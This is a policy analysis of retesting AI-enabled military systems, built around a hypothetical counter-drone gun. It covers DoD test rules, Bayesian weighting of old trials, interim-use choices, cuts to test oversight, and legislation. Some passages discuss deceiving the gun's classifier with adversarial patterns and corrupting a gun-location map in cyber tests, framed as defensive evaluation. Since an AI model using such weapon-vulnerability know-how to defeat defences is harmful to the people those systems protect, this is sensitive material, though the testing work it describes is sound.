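A surveillance drone gets new software that saves time by routing it closer to enemy positions. On a typical flight it now passes within range of six machine guns instead of two. Each gun it passes has a 5% chance of hitting it, and 40% of hits destroy the drone, so each gun has a 2% chance of destroying it.

The risk of losing the drone rises from about 4% to 11% per flight, so its chance of surviving ten flights falls from 67% to 30%. Testers can calculate this severe loss of survivability without repeating live-fire tests, because the drone is no more fragile than before.

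Testers should therefore use simulation for the live-fire evaluation and check it against real flights past crews who track the drone with instruments instead of shooting at it. An operational test can supply those flights and also show whether the change is worthwhile, since a commander might accept more losses to find targets sooner.

Physical firing would be justified if the new route exposed the drone to a different kind of damage. For instance, if earlier tests covered only missile fragments at high altitude, they would provide little evidence of how a machine-gun bullet fired from below affects the battery. If the planner relies on a shared map of enemy guns, testers should also try to corrupt that map in a cyber test, because false entries could send the drone directly over the guns.

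### Researchers publish a new way to deceive a classifier

In the last case, the system hasn't changed. Researchers publish a type of pattern that makes image classifiers mislabel objects, and the counter-drone gun depends on an image classifier.

Testers should quickly run an electronic test of the gun against the deception. They can start by applying the technique to stored images on a spare copy of the gun's computer. If recognition falls, they should put the pattern on a friendly drone and fly it past the camera, because a trick that works on a digital image may fail on a real object that is distant, blurred or badly lit. If the classifier recognizes 35 of 100 altered images but 44 of 50 passes by the painted drone, the published method is much less dangerous than it first appeared. If the classifier fails both tests, crews need a warning that day, and a trial should establish whether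 radar and alert soldiers can make up for its errors.

Shooting at the gun would add nothing, because the pattern painted on the drones doesn't change how fragments damage the gun. Firing the gun at painted drones would be useful only if the pattern also shifted the gun's aim point.

Paperwork could take longer than the test. For programs on the oversight list, Manual 5000.99 requires testers to submit the final plan at least 30 days before a test begins. The manual directs testers to use a previously approved plan for regression tests, and a program could prepare for new deceptions similarly, by getting a general test plan approved before a new deception is published. Passing the test would show only that the gun withstands the method testers tried, and an enemy may improve on that method.

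### Public findings from 2025 and 2026

We found no public live-fire or survivability results from 2025 or 2026 about the AI in a named system. Such results would most likely appear in the program chapters of the test director's annual report. Much of this work is classified, so tests may have taken place without public results.

According to the report's summary, the office assessed the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal 2025 and judged six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of vulnerability to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years it had judged 30% survivable. The summary doesn't separate systems with AI from the rest. The office also lists as complete a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems, but the entry contains only a title and a status.

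News stories can mislead because they use "live-fire" more loosely. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (1 December 2026) reported that an uncrewed combat aircraft had fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. A successful firing doesn't establish what the missile would do to its target or whether the aircraft would survive being shot at.

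Older results have also become harder to find since the test director's office took its public reports off its website, a step that members of Congress have challenged, according to Terrill. The department said it removed the reports to strengthen operational security, but anyone with the direct links could still open the files on 17 August. POGO has since published links to them.

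## How much to retest, and how the system is used meanwhile

A full operational test is the largest of several possible responses to a retest trigger. If the counter-drone gun receives a corrected ammunition counter, replaying recordings for an afternoon may be enough, but if it receives a new classifier, only a trial with soldiers can show whether they can still protect the airfield. Results can take months, so the program also has to decide how crews should use the gun in the meantime.

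### Six responses, from a records review to a full test

| Response | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of records | Whether earlier tests already covered the change | Anything those tests didn't measure |
| Automated regression test | Whether new software handles stored recordings as well as the old | How it handles new conditions, or how crews react |
| Simulation | Roughly how the gun would do in raids too large or dangerous to stage | Effects that nobody built into the simulation |
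| Silent running of a new model beside the old one | How the two models differ on live data | What crews would do with the new model's alarms |
| Limited trial with troops | Whether crews can handle one specific change | How the unit performs across all its missions |
| Full operational test | Whether the unit can accomplish its missions in the tested conditions | Very rare failures, and habits that take months to form |

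A program should choose the least expensive response that can answer the question the trigger raised. The Department of Defense's software manual, *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024), takes a similar approach. Under the manual, developers and testers run a series of checks on each release, starting with small pieces of code, and operational testers must run a separate test when the data from development are insufficient.

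In silent running, the new classifier receives the same live images as the old one, but the crew sees only the old one's alarms. Suppose the two classifiers label 10,000 objects in a month and disagree about 100. Reviewers need to identify only those 100 objects to find the difference in errors. If the new classifier was right about 70 and the old one about 30, the new one made 40 fewer errors, and chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The Department of Defense manual on AI mentions *differential testing*, the general method of looking for faults by comparing the outputs of similar programs.

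Silent running can't reveal a drone that both classifiers missed. At an airfield with 80 hostile drones a year, a month of silent running would include only about seven, so the comparison would mostly show how the classifiers handle birds. And if the labels determine where the camera points next, the old classifier's labels will affect which images the new one receives.

Simulation lets testers explore dangerous failures safely. For example, they could feed the gun's computer a raid of 30 drones while its camera is failing. But if the programmers assume that a soldier always takes four seconds to respond to an alarm, the results can't show that soldiers slow down after an hour of false alarms. Putting real soldiers at the simulator helps, although they may react differently because they know no drone is coming.

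Under the AI manual, testers must evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions, and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Testers can't measure these abilities with recordings or silent running. CNAS, a Washington research institute, also cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance (2025).

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment with AIs that fought simulated battles. The researchers planted faults in the AIs, so that in certain situations an AI stopped attacking and moved toward the enemy. People who understood the AI better made better choices about when to use it and compensated for its faults when they did. The researchers suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may produce better team results than a more capable one. The crew could therefore stop fewer drones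 even with a classifier that performed better in a silent comparison.

A limited trial should use many crews, even if each crew faces only a few drones. If three crews each face 40 drones, the trial produces 120 results, but they are not independent because a slow crew is likely to be slow every time. If results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1, the earlier correction for clusters reduces those 120 results to the equivalent of about 24 independent ones. Twelve crews facing ten drones each also produce 120 results, but these are equivalent to about 63 independent ones.

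Even a full test can overstate how alert crews will be in service. Soldiers who know that testers are watching, and who see drones every day for two weeks, will probably stay alert. Complacency may develop only after months of quiet watches.

### Consequence and uncertainty

To choose among these responses, a program can use the mission-based risk assessment that it already keeps for live-fire testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), on test strategies, requires this assessment to inform the scope of testing. The manual's example uses system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. For the gun, the steps might be:

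1. List the losses, such as a drone destroying a parked aircraft or the crew shooting down a friendly helicopter.
2. Identify what the crew would have done, or failed to do, in each case.
3. Work out how the change could lead to that mistake. A new camera might, for example, make drones hard to recognize against snow.
4. Rate the consequence, and how uncertain the program is about the chance of failure.
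5. Choose a response that would reduce the uncertainty enough for a decision.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. The size of a retest should also depend on how uncertain that probability is, because a test can reduce the uncertainty but not the risk itself.

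| Consequence of failure | The program knows the failure rate well | The program doesn't know the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | Repair the fault or restrict use | Hold a trial with troops |
| Minor | Review the records | Run a regression test or a silent comparison |

When a fault is serious but well understood, the program should spend the money on a repair and then test the repaired version, rather than run another large test of the faulty one. If replays have already shown that the classifier mislabels about a quarter of helicopters flying straight at the camera, another trial of the same classifier would mostly confirm that result.

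The manual's version of the assessment concentrates on enemy threats. A program should also assess changes that no enemy caused, because careless retraining can damage a mission as much as an attack can. The ratings are judgments, and a program short of money has an incentive to rate its uncertainty as low. Anyone who gives a low rating should be able to cite a test that supports it, such as a trial in snow if the uncertainty is about snow.

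### Reusing the original test

Suppose the program installs a new camera, retrains the classifier and holds a limited trial. The gun recognizes 34 of 40 hostile drones, or 85%. Forty drones are a small sample, so the program has to decide how much weight to give the original result of 180 out of 200.

Bayesian statistics lets the program count it in part. The calculation starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every recognition rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the plausible rates follow a curve called a Beta distribution, written Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The average of that curve is the estimated rate:

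(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A *power prior* gives the old results a weight *w*, from 0 if the program ignores them to 1 if it counts them in full. Medical statisticians use the method to borrow evidence from earlier trials, and *From priors to performance* (2026) credits it to Ibrahim and Chen, who proposed it in 2000. For the gun, the distribution is:

Beta(1 + 34 + 180w, 1 + 6 + 20w)

At a weight of one quarter, the 200 old trials count as 50, with 45 successes and 5 failures. The estimated rate is then 80 / 92, or 87%.

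| Weight of the old trials | Distribution | Estimated rate | 95% range | Chance that the true rate is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(35, 7) | 83% | 71% to 93% | 26% |
| 0.25 | Beta(80, 12) | 87% | 79% to 93% | 3% |
| 1 | Beta(215, 27) | 89% | 85% to 92% | 0.01% |

The estimates differ by less than six percentage points, but the weight given to the old trials could still determine whether the gun stays in service. If 80% is the lowest acceptable level, there is a one-in-four chance that the gun is unacceptable if an official ignores the old trials, and almost no chance if the official counts them in full.

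The new trial can't show which official is right. A gun that still recognizes 90% of drones would score 34 or lower about 21% of the time, and a gun whose recognition rate has fallen to 80% would score 34 or higher about 29% of the time. Some methods set the weight given to the old data automatically by comparing it with the new data. But *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) points out that this weight can still depend on choices that statisticians make in advance.

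The weight is therefore a judgment about how similar the old and new systems are, and engineers should defend it with facts about the change. A new camera bracket might justify a weight near 1, while a replacement model might justify a weight of 0 for recognition. The weight should also depend on the conditions, because desert trials provide little evidence about performance in snow, even if the software is identical.

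Reusing old results makes it easier for a bad gun to pass. Suppose the gun passes if the program is at least 95% sure that it recognizes more than 80% of drones. If the program ignores the old trials, the gun needs 37 successes in 40 new trials. It needs 34 if the old trials get a weight of one quarter, and only 23 if they get full weight. A gun that recognizes just 80% of drones would pass about 3% of the time with the old trials ignored, 29% at a quarter weight, and almost always at full weight.

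*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023) explains that, for a simple one-sided test, borrowing old evidence gives no better chance of detecting a real effect than an ordinary test that allows the same rate of false positives. Borrowing helps only if the old evidence applies. Officials should set the weight given to that evidence before the new trial, since anyone who sees the results first could raise the weight until the gun passes.

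US rules encourage programs to reuse earlier test data but offer little guidance on how much weight to give it. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 recommends Bayesian methods and calls for a review of earlier data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. Manual 5000.100 lists nine example factors for deciding how much independent testing a program needs and how much earlier data it can use. They include the system's complexity and how closely the test environment reflects operations. None directly covers how much the system has changed since the earlier test, so a program should add that factor itself.

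### Combat and exercises as a substitute

Someone judging how the gun performs in war could reasonably prefer combat data to test data. A unit in combat can produce far more data than a test. At a front-line base that faces 20 hostile drones a day, ten days provide as many encounters as the gun's original test. The enemy chooses the drones, the weather is real, and the crews are tired and afraid. Where tactics change within weeks, a test range may still be preparing copies of a drone that the enemy no longer flies.

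The official rules partly support this view. Instruction 5000.98 allows combat data in the alternative to a full live-fire test, includes combat data in its definition of "live data", and directs test organizations to use exercises as much as they can.

But combat rarely provides a controlled comparison. Suppose a base uses the old software during a foggy autumn and the new software during a clearer winter:

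| Conditions | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 92 of 100 drones recognized (92%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Fog | 70 of 100 (70%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| All weather | 162 of 200 (81%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The new software did worse in both kinds of weather but looks better overall because it faced less fog. Sorting the results by weather solves the problem here, but analysts can't sort by a difference that nobody recorded, such as a change in how high the enemy flies.

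A program can partly control for differences in conditions by randomly choosing half the guns at each base to receive the update first. Both versions then face the same enemy in the same weather. This is acceptable only after the new version has passed the cheaper checks, because crews will depend on it.

Large numbers don't make up for missing ground truth. If half of the missed drones leave no record, more encounters only make the wrong estimate more precise. Gathering evidence from real encounters also puts people at risk in a way that a test doesn't. Over 200 real encounters, a gun whose recognition has fallen from 90% to 80% misses about 20 more hostile drones. On a test range, those drones would be friendly and would hurt nobody.

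Field data can replace a retest if the version in question is already in use, the relevant conditions have occurred, and radar or another independent sensor recorded what was there. To learn whether an update helped, analysts also need a fair comparison. Field data can't show that an update is safe before crews depend on it, or how the gun will perform somewhere it has never been.

Exercises avoid some of these problems. The organizers know where each friendly drone was, so testers have a reliable record to check the system against, and a missed drone does no damage. However, the organizers mainly want to train the unit, and they may leave out the jamming or night raids that testers need. A test agency that joins the planning early can ask for these and put recorders on the guns, probably for much less than a separate trial would cost.

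### Using the gun while the retest is pending

Until the results arrive, the unit can continue to use the gun, limit where or when crews use it, supervise it more closely, return to earlier software, or withdraw it.

**Continued use** is reasonable when performance has declined slightly and the consequences are minor. The decision should still be written down and given an end date, because otherwise crews may not know that anyone doubts the gun. Military Times reported in July 2026 that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" because of workforce cuts.

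Telling crews exactly what is wrong takes little effort. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies in which 225 people worked with AI in three fields. Descriptions of how the model performed on particular groups of cases could help people correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. A warning that the classifier misses one drone in three against wet snow is therefore likely to help a crew more than an order to be careful.

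**Limits on place or mission** suit a fault that occurs only in known conditions. If recognition has worsened only at night, the crew can rely on the gun by day and post extra lookouts after dark. But if the crew switches the gun off at night, the gun will collect no more night data, so reports from service can't show when it is safe to lift the limit. The crew could avoid this by leaving the classifier running at night without acting on its alarms.

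**Closer supervision** works better against false alarms than against missed drones, because a supervisor who reviews alarms doesn't see drones that didn't trigger one. It also takes time. A drone flying at 30 meters per second covers the last 900 meters in 30 seconds, so a ten-second radio check takes a third of that time. If ten drones arrive together and each must be checked one after another, the checks will take 100 seconds, by which time the attack will be over.

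**Returning to an earlier version**, or *rollback*, can fix a fault that an update introduced. It is unlikely to help against a new enemy drone, which the older classifier wasn't trained on either. The older software may also be incompatible with a new camera or have a security hole that the update closed. Manual 5000.96 requires operational testers to validate rollback procedures in realistic conditions, so program staff should know before an emergency whether they work.

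Crews may need retraining after a rollback, as they may after an update, because those who have adjusted to the new classifier's mistakes may trust the old one where it is unreliable.

**Withdrawal** removes both the danger the gun poses and the protection it provides. Officials should therefore compare the flawed gun with the defense troops would have without it. Suppose the degraded gun stops 45% of hostile drones, soldiers with rifles would stop 10%, and one in 20 drones that get through kills someone. Suppose also that the classifier sometimes mislabels friendly helicopters, and that these errors would kill an average of 0.4 people per quarter. Switching the gun off whenever helicopters are due, a tenth of the time, would prevent those deaths.

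| Choice | Expected deaths per quarter at a front-line base with 100 hostile drones | Expected deaths per quarter at a quiet port with 2 hostile drones |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| Gun off only when helicopters are due | 2.93 | 0.06 |
| Withdrawal | 4.50 | 0.09 |

Although the gun and its fault are the same at both sites, withdrawal is the worst choice at the front-line base and continued use is the worst at the port. The partial limit is best at both. But these figures assume that drones arrive evenly through the day. If the enemy learned the helicopter schedule and attacked only during flights, the partial limit would leave the front-line base as exposed as if it had no gun.

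Withdrawing a system that recommends targets for planned strikes is usually easier to justify than withdrawing one that defends an airfield. Commanders can often postpone a strike or have analysts check the target by hand, but they don't control when an enemy attacks.

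## Who decides on a retest, and the dispute over speed

If the counter-drone gun starts to miss drones, the unit's commander can restrict its use that night. Getting a retest takes longer because the soldiers who see the problem, the testers who could run a trial and the officials who control the money work for different organizations.

### Who writes, sees, orders and pays

Most of the rules are in Instruction 5000.98, formally the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

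| Task | Who does it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the triggers | The program manager, in coordination with the operational test agency and live-fire organizations | The manager's superiors, and the test director if the triggers are also in a listed program's test strategy |
| Release the data | The program manager | The test director, who has a legal right to see the department's records |
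| Hold the retest | The military department, through the program manager and the test agency | The Secretary of Defense or Congress, either of which can demand a test |
| Pay for it | The military department, normally from the program's budget | The test director, who can only make recommendations on budgets |

The instruction gives no independent official a general power to order a retest of a fielded system. The test director can stop a test from starting by refusing to approve the test plan for a program on the oversight list, but troops can keep using the system without the test. The main exception is in Directive 3000.09, which lets the director require more testing when an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon gains a new operating state.

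The director can also put a program on the oversight list because it is a "militarily significant change to an existing system". A replacement classifier might qualify, and the director would then review the plans for testing it. But someone has to tell the director's office about the change, and the office needs staff to follow up.

Congress can restrict a system's use until it is tested. The fiscal 2027 defense bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December 2026 would bar trainee pilots from operating the T-7 training jet pending tests and corrective actions. Such a ban is hard to ignore, but legislation is too slow for a classifier that changes every month.

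Access to data depends heavily on the program manager. The instruction requires that people with the right clearance and a need to know get prompt access to datasets "as data are made available by program managers". Testers can see what the manager has released but may not know what is missing. The instruction's list of datasets covers program and test records and doesn't mention logs from units in service. A careful test agency would ask for a direct copy of those logs.

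Retests are hard to budget for because nobody knows in advance when one will be required. The program manager must have resources ready 30 days before a formal test, but military departments settle their budgets long before that. A manager who needs $2 million for a retest in March may have to take it from repairs or the next software update.

A shared fund would help because it would tie up less money than separate reserves. Suppose 20 programs each have a 10% chance per year of needing a $2 million trial. If every program kept its own reserve, the department would set aside $40 million. A shared fund of $8 million would cover the cost in about 96% of years, because more than four programs would rarely need a trial in the same year. The fund could still run short if one new enemy drone affected many programs at once.

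Congress may also loosen the rules on spending. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, section 1511 of its May draft would let the department use any of its main types of funds throughout the life of software. That could make it easier to pay for a retest after an update, though it wouldn't add any money.

### The manager's conflict of interest

Even an honest program manager can choose a poor alarm threshold, because the program pays to respond to alarms while someone else is harmed when a decline in performance goes undetected.

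Splitting up the costs in the earlier comparison of alarm thresholds, with a $20,000 replay after each alarm, shows how far apart these interests can be.

| Alarm if the classifier recognizes fewer than | Average cost of replays to the program, per check | Average damage from missed declines, per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | $900 | $56,000 | $57,000 |
| 85 of 100 | $2,500 | $13,000 | $15,500 |
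| 88 of 100 | $5,600 | $2,500 | $8,100 |

A manager who looks only at the program's budget would choose a threshold of 80, which costs the program the least but the armed forces as a whole the most.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that the manager knows the system best. The manager's engineers know that the classifier depends on a particular image-shrinking routine, and an outside official might not. The instruction also requires the manager to work with a test team that includes operational testers, live-fire testers, users, intelligence staff and experts in fields such as statistics and AI. At least one of them would probably object to an absurd threshold.

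Testers have biased incentives too, because they don't pay for the trial or answer for the delay, but people will blame them if they miss a fault. If every alarm led directly to a $2 million trial, a tester who wanted only to avoid missed declines would still choose 88, by far the most expensive choice in the earlier comparison.

These are good reasons to let the manager draft the triggers, but not to leave the final decision with the manager, since the test agency has no veto. The agency's head should have to sign the triggers, and the service's senior leaders should settle disputes in writing. If a shared fund also paid for unplanned trials, the manager would have less reason to resist them.

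### Fast acquisition routes

The instruction largely exempts two fast routes from follow-on operational tests. The *urgent capability* route is for equipment the department can field in under two years to meet a pressing need. The *middle tier of acquisition* is for programs that quickly build prototypes or quickly field equipment needing little further development.

Both routes include other tests. An urgent program must schedule an assessment after deployment to help officials decide what to do with the system next. A middle-tier program holds an *operational demonstration*. If the system will go straight into long-term service, the testers must plan that demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. These are sensible ways to test a new system quickly, but they come early in its life.

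Suppose the Army buys the counter-drone gun through the urgent route. Units receive it after eight months, and testers assess it four months later. In month 20, while the program is still on that route, the maker installs a new camera. The program manager still has to write trigger criteria, as every program manager does, but the follow-on test that those criteria would normally prompt doesn't apply to the program. The Army could still hold an equivalent trial under another name, but the rules don't require it.

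The exemption covers programs "pursuing" either route, so it arguably ends when a program moves to another route or into long-term service. A program could remove the doubt by stating in its test strategy that the ordinary grounds for follow-on testing apply as soon as the first unit receives the system. Live-fire testing has no such exemption.

The fast routes also get little outside oversight. In fiscal 2024 the test director's office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of middle-tier programs, according to Military Times (2026). As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier programs. The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that the military departments could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO's published summary cites no program that has done so.

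### The test director's office since May 2025

Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 cut the office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so the order removed fewer people than posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

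Federal law requires the office to report on a major program's first operational test, but most follow-on testing of fielded systems rests on department policy, which makes it "non-statutory." If the office cut back to its legal minimum, retests would probably be among the first work it dropped.

The oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173, a drop of about 35%, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, which conflicts with the other published accounts.) The workload per post still grew, from about two programs for every authorized post before the cuts to nearly four by September 2025, when staffing had recovered to 45. Both ratios understate the load on each evaluator, because the staff counts include administrators.

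GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They told GAO that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Work also stopped on a support contract, which disrupted the officers' access to test data for about two months. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the department needs its own digital store of test data, so that the office would no longer depend on a contractor's.

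The totals understate how much some of the changes affect AI. Military Times reports that the reorganization eliminated the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, though the office added units for cyber and space. The reorganization also removed the senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Without them, an evaluator may have less support when asking a reluctant service to repeat a test.

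Congress has asked for the reasoning behind the cuts. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees wrote that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts. They also cited section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The office missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected testing.

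The evidence so far shows that the testing office has lost capacity, but not that a faulty weapon has reached troops as a result. Military Times notes that GAO found a risk of this but no confirmed case. This absence is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer evaluators will also document fewer faults.

### A 30-day target and a board that waives rules

In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release. The target covers commercial frontier models, so it wouldn't apply to the gun's classifier. The strategy also makes this speed a main criterion for future model purchases.

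The target is hard to reconcile with the rules for operational tests. For a program on the oversight list, the normal 30-day wait between submitting a test plan and starting the test would take up the whole period the target allows, unless the parties agreed on a shorter wait or the director had already approved a general plan for new models.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible barriers to rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

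On its face, the board's power covers the rules on retest triggers, because those rules come from an instruction and a manual. The board couldn't waive the live-fire statute or the legal requirement for an initial operational test of a major program. A system therefore has the least legal protection in the years after full production begins, when its software changes most.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sets up the board. Since August 2025 that official has also overseen the chief AI office, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of how the department puts its AI principles into practice. This makes one official responsible for speeding up AI, for waiving the rules that slow it down and, with the test director, for revising test policy. A waiver of a retest should at least go to the test director in writing, with an end date.

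In June, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and also for assurance that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That definition supports retesting a system that moves somewhere new.

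Two other parts of the memorandum bear on retests:

- Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would close much of the gap left by hosted models.
- The Secretary, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods. These must cover how to sustain high-security AI systems as well as how to check new ones.

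The public text doesn't mention the test director or the operational test agencies. It also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting a loss of performance, but doesn't use the term again.

Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for requiring the deployment of new models within a month. The public text contains no such deadline, though the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. Their broader and stronger criticism is that the memorandum provides no dedicated money for assurance and puts no single office in charge of it. They also report that in May the department increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

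### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has already required one department-wide assessment of important AI systems. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team, led by the chief AI officer, to write common standards for assessing AI models |
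| 1 January 2027 | Name organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its duties to a successor |

The framework must include test procedures and "time periods for validating" models. These periods are the closest the section comes to requiring retests, because they could work like expiry dates. If the team set them at 12 months, every major system would need a new check each year. But the section lets the team choose the length, and it requires only one round of assessments.

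Many weapons would also fall outside the section. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and be linked to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A widely used planning tool might qualify, but a counter-drone gun with 60 trained operators wouldn't, even though an error could kill someone. The law's list of team members includes technology and acquisition officials but omits the test director and the operational test agencies. The Secretary can add them and should, because they know the most about testing systems with troops.

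In the House committee's May draft for fiscal 2027, Section 1512 would have the chief AI officer create a framework for rapidly approving and deploying models on the department's shared AI platforms. Section 1513, however, would revise policy on autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force, requiring rules on testing, oversight and "rapid revalidation", scaled to the risk.

"Rapid revalidation" could be a useful middle course between no retest and a full trial if the policy says which changes require it, who carries it out and what happens to the system in the meantime. If the policy leaves all three decisions to the program manager, it will add little to Instruction 5000.98. Outside groups have pressed for more, including the Center for American Progress, whose *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges lawmakers to use the bill to protect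 safety, ethics and legal obligations.

On 8 December 2026, the House committee released what Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calls the final version of the bill, but the chambers still had differences to resolve and the bill was not yet law. Section 212 of the House text covers the test director's deputies and the availability of annual reports, two subjects that critics of the reorganization had raised. Section 218 covers an alternative test route for selected programs.

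### The British approach

The United Kingdom's main rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Each major defence organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it follows the directive. Assurance continues throughout a system's life, so the team responsible for a system must reconsider the evidence and risks when the system changes. Higher-risk cases go to more senior officials and, in the most serious cases, to ministers.

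If the counter-drone gun were given a new camera, the British project team would revisit its own risk assessment, and the senior officer could question the result. This makes one identifiable person responsible for the process, whereas the American trigger rules don't assign that responsibility to anyone above the level of the program. But that person belongs to the organization that wants to use the gun. Britain has no equivalent of the American test director, who has a legal duty to report independently to the legislature. It relies more on senior officials inside each organization being willing to delay their own projects.

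### Field first or test first?

The best argument for fast fielding is that delay also kills people. Hegseth's strategy says the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Where enemy drones change as fast as they do in Ukraine, the results of a long trial may be out of date by the time it ends. Units can report problems within days, and developers can fix them. Some critics accept part of this case. Kane and Chaudhry write that many of the barriers the department removed were long overdue to go.

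The best argument for independent retesting is that the people closest to a system often can't see its failures. Crews notice false alarms more readily than missed drones, and a program's engineers test for the faults they have thought of. A flaw in shared software affects every unit at once. Congress created the test director's office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had performed badly, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. Independent tests can also speed up adoption, since soldiers tend to avoid a system they don't trust.

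To settle the dispute for a particular system, one would compare the harm from delaying a good update with the harm from using a flawed one. Suppose a front-line base faces 20 hostile drones a day, and its gun's classifier recognizes 80% of them. An update would raise this to 90% if it works, but lower it to 60% if it is flawed. Each day that a test delays a good update, the gun fails to recognize two drones that it could have recognized with the update. Each day that crews use a flawed update, the gun fails to recognize four more drones than before.

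If a test would always detect the flaw, fielding first leads to fewer missed drones on average when the chance of a flaw is below:

drones missed through delay / (drones missed through delay + extra drones missed through the flaw)

| | Crews notice a flaw after 10 days | Crews notice a flaw after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The test takes 90 days | 82% | 33% |
| The test takes 7 days | 26% | 4% |

Making tests faster weakens the case for skipping them. If a test takes 90 days and crews are alert, the base should field the update first unless it is very likely to be flawed. If a test takes one week and a flaw would stay hidden for months, the base should test first unless the update is almost certainly sound.

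The case for testing first is stronger for software that recommends targets for planned strikes, because delay usually does less harm and returning to an earlier version can't undo a strike on a school.

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of speed. But much of the dispute is about facts that the department could collect:

- **How often do updates that pass a program's own checks fail with troops?** If independent testers examined 100 such updates and found no serious flaws, the true rate could still be about 3%. That would be low enough to field first in three of the four cases above, and only just low enough in the fourth.
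- **How long do flaws stay hidden in service?** The department could find out by comparing the date of each harmful update with the date of the first report about it.
- **How much of a retest's length is testing?** If a 90-day retest consists of ten days of trials and 80 days of waiting for money, a range and signatures, most of the delay has nothing to do with the test itself. Cutting the staff who review test plans could even make the wait longer.
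- **What do independent testers find that the program's testers missed?** If the answer is very little, the department could save money by relying on the program's tests for routine updates.

Both sides should find faster testing the easiest reform to accept. In December 2025, GAO recommended early, repeated testing, but according to the August letter from members of Congress, the department and the services had not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations.
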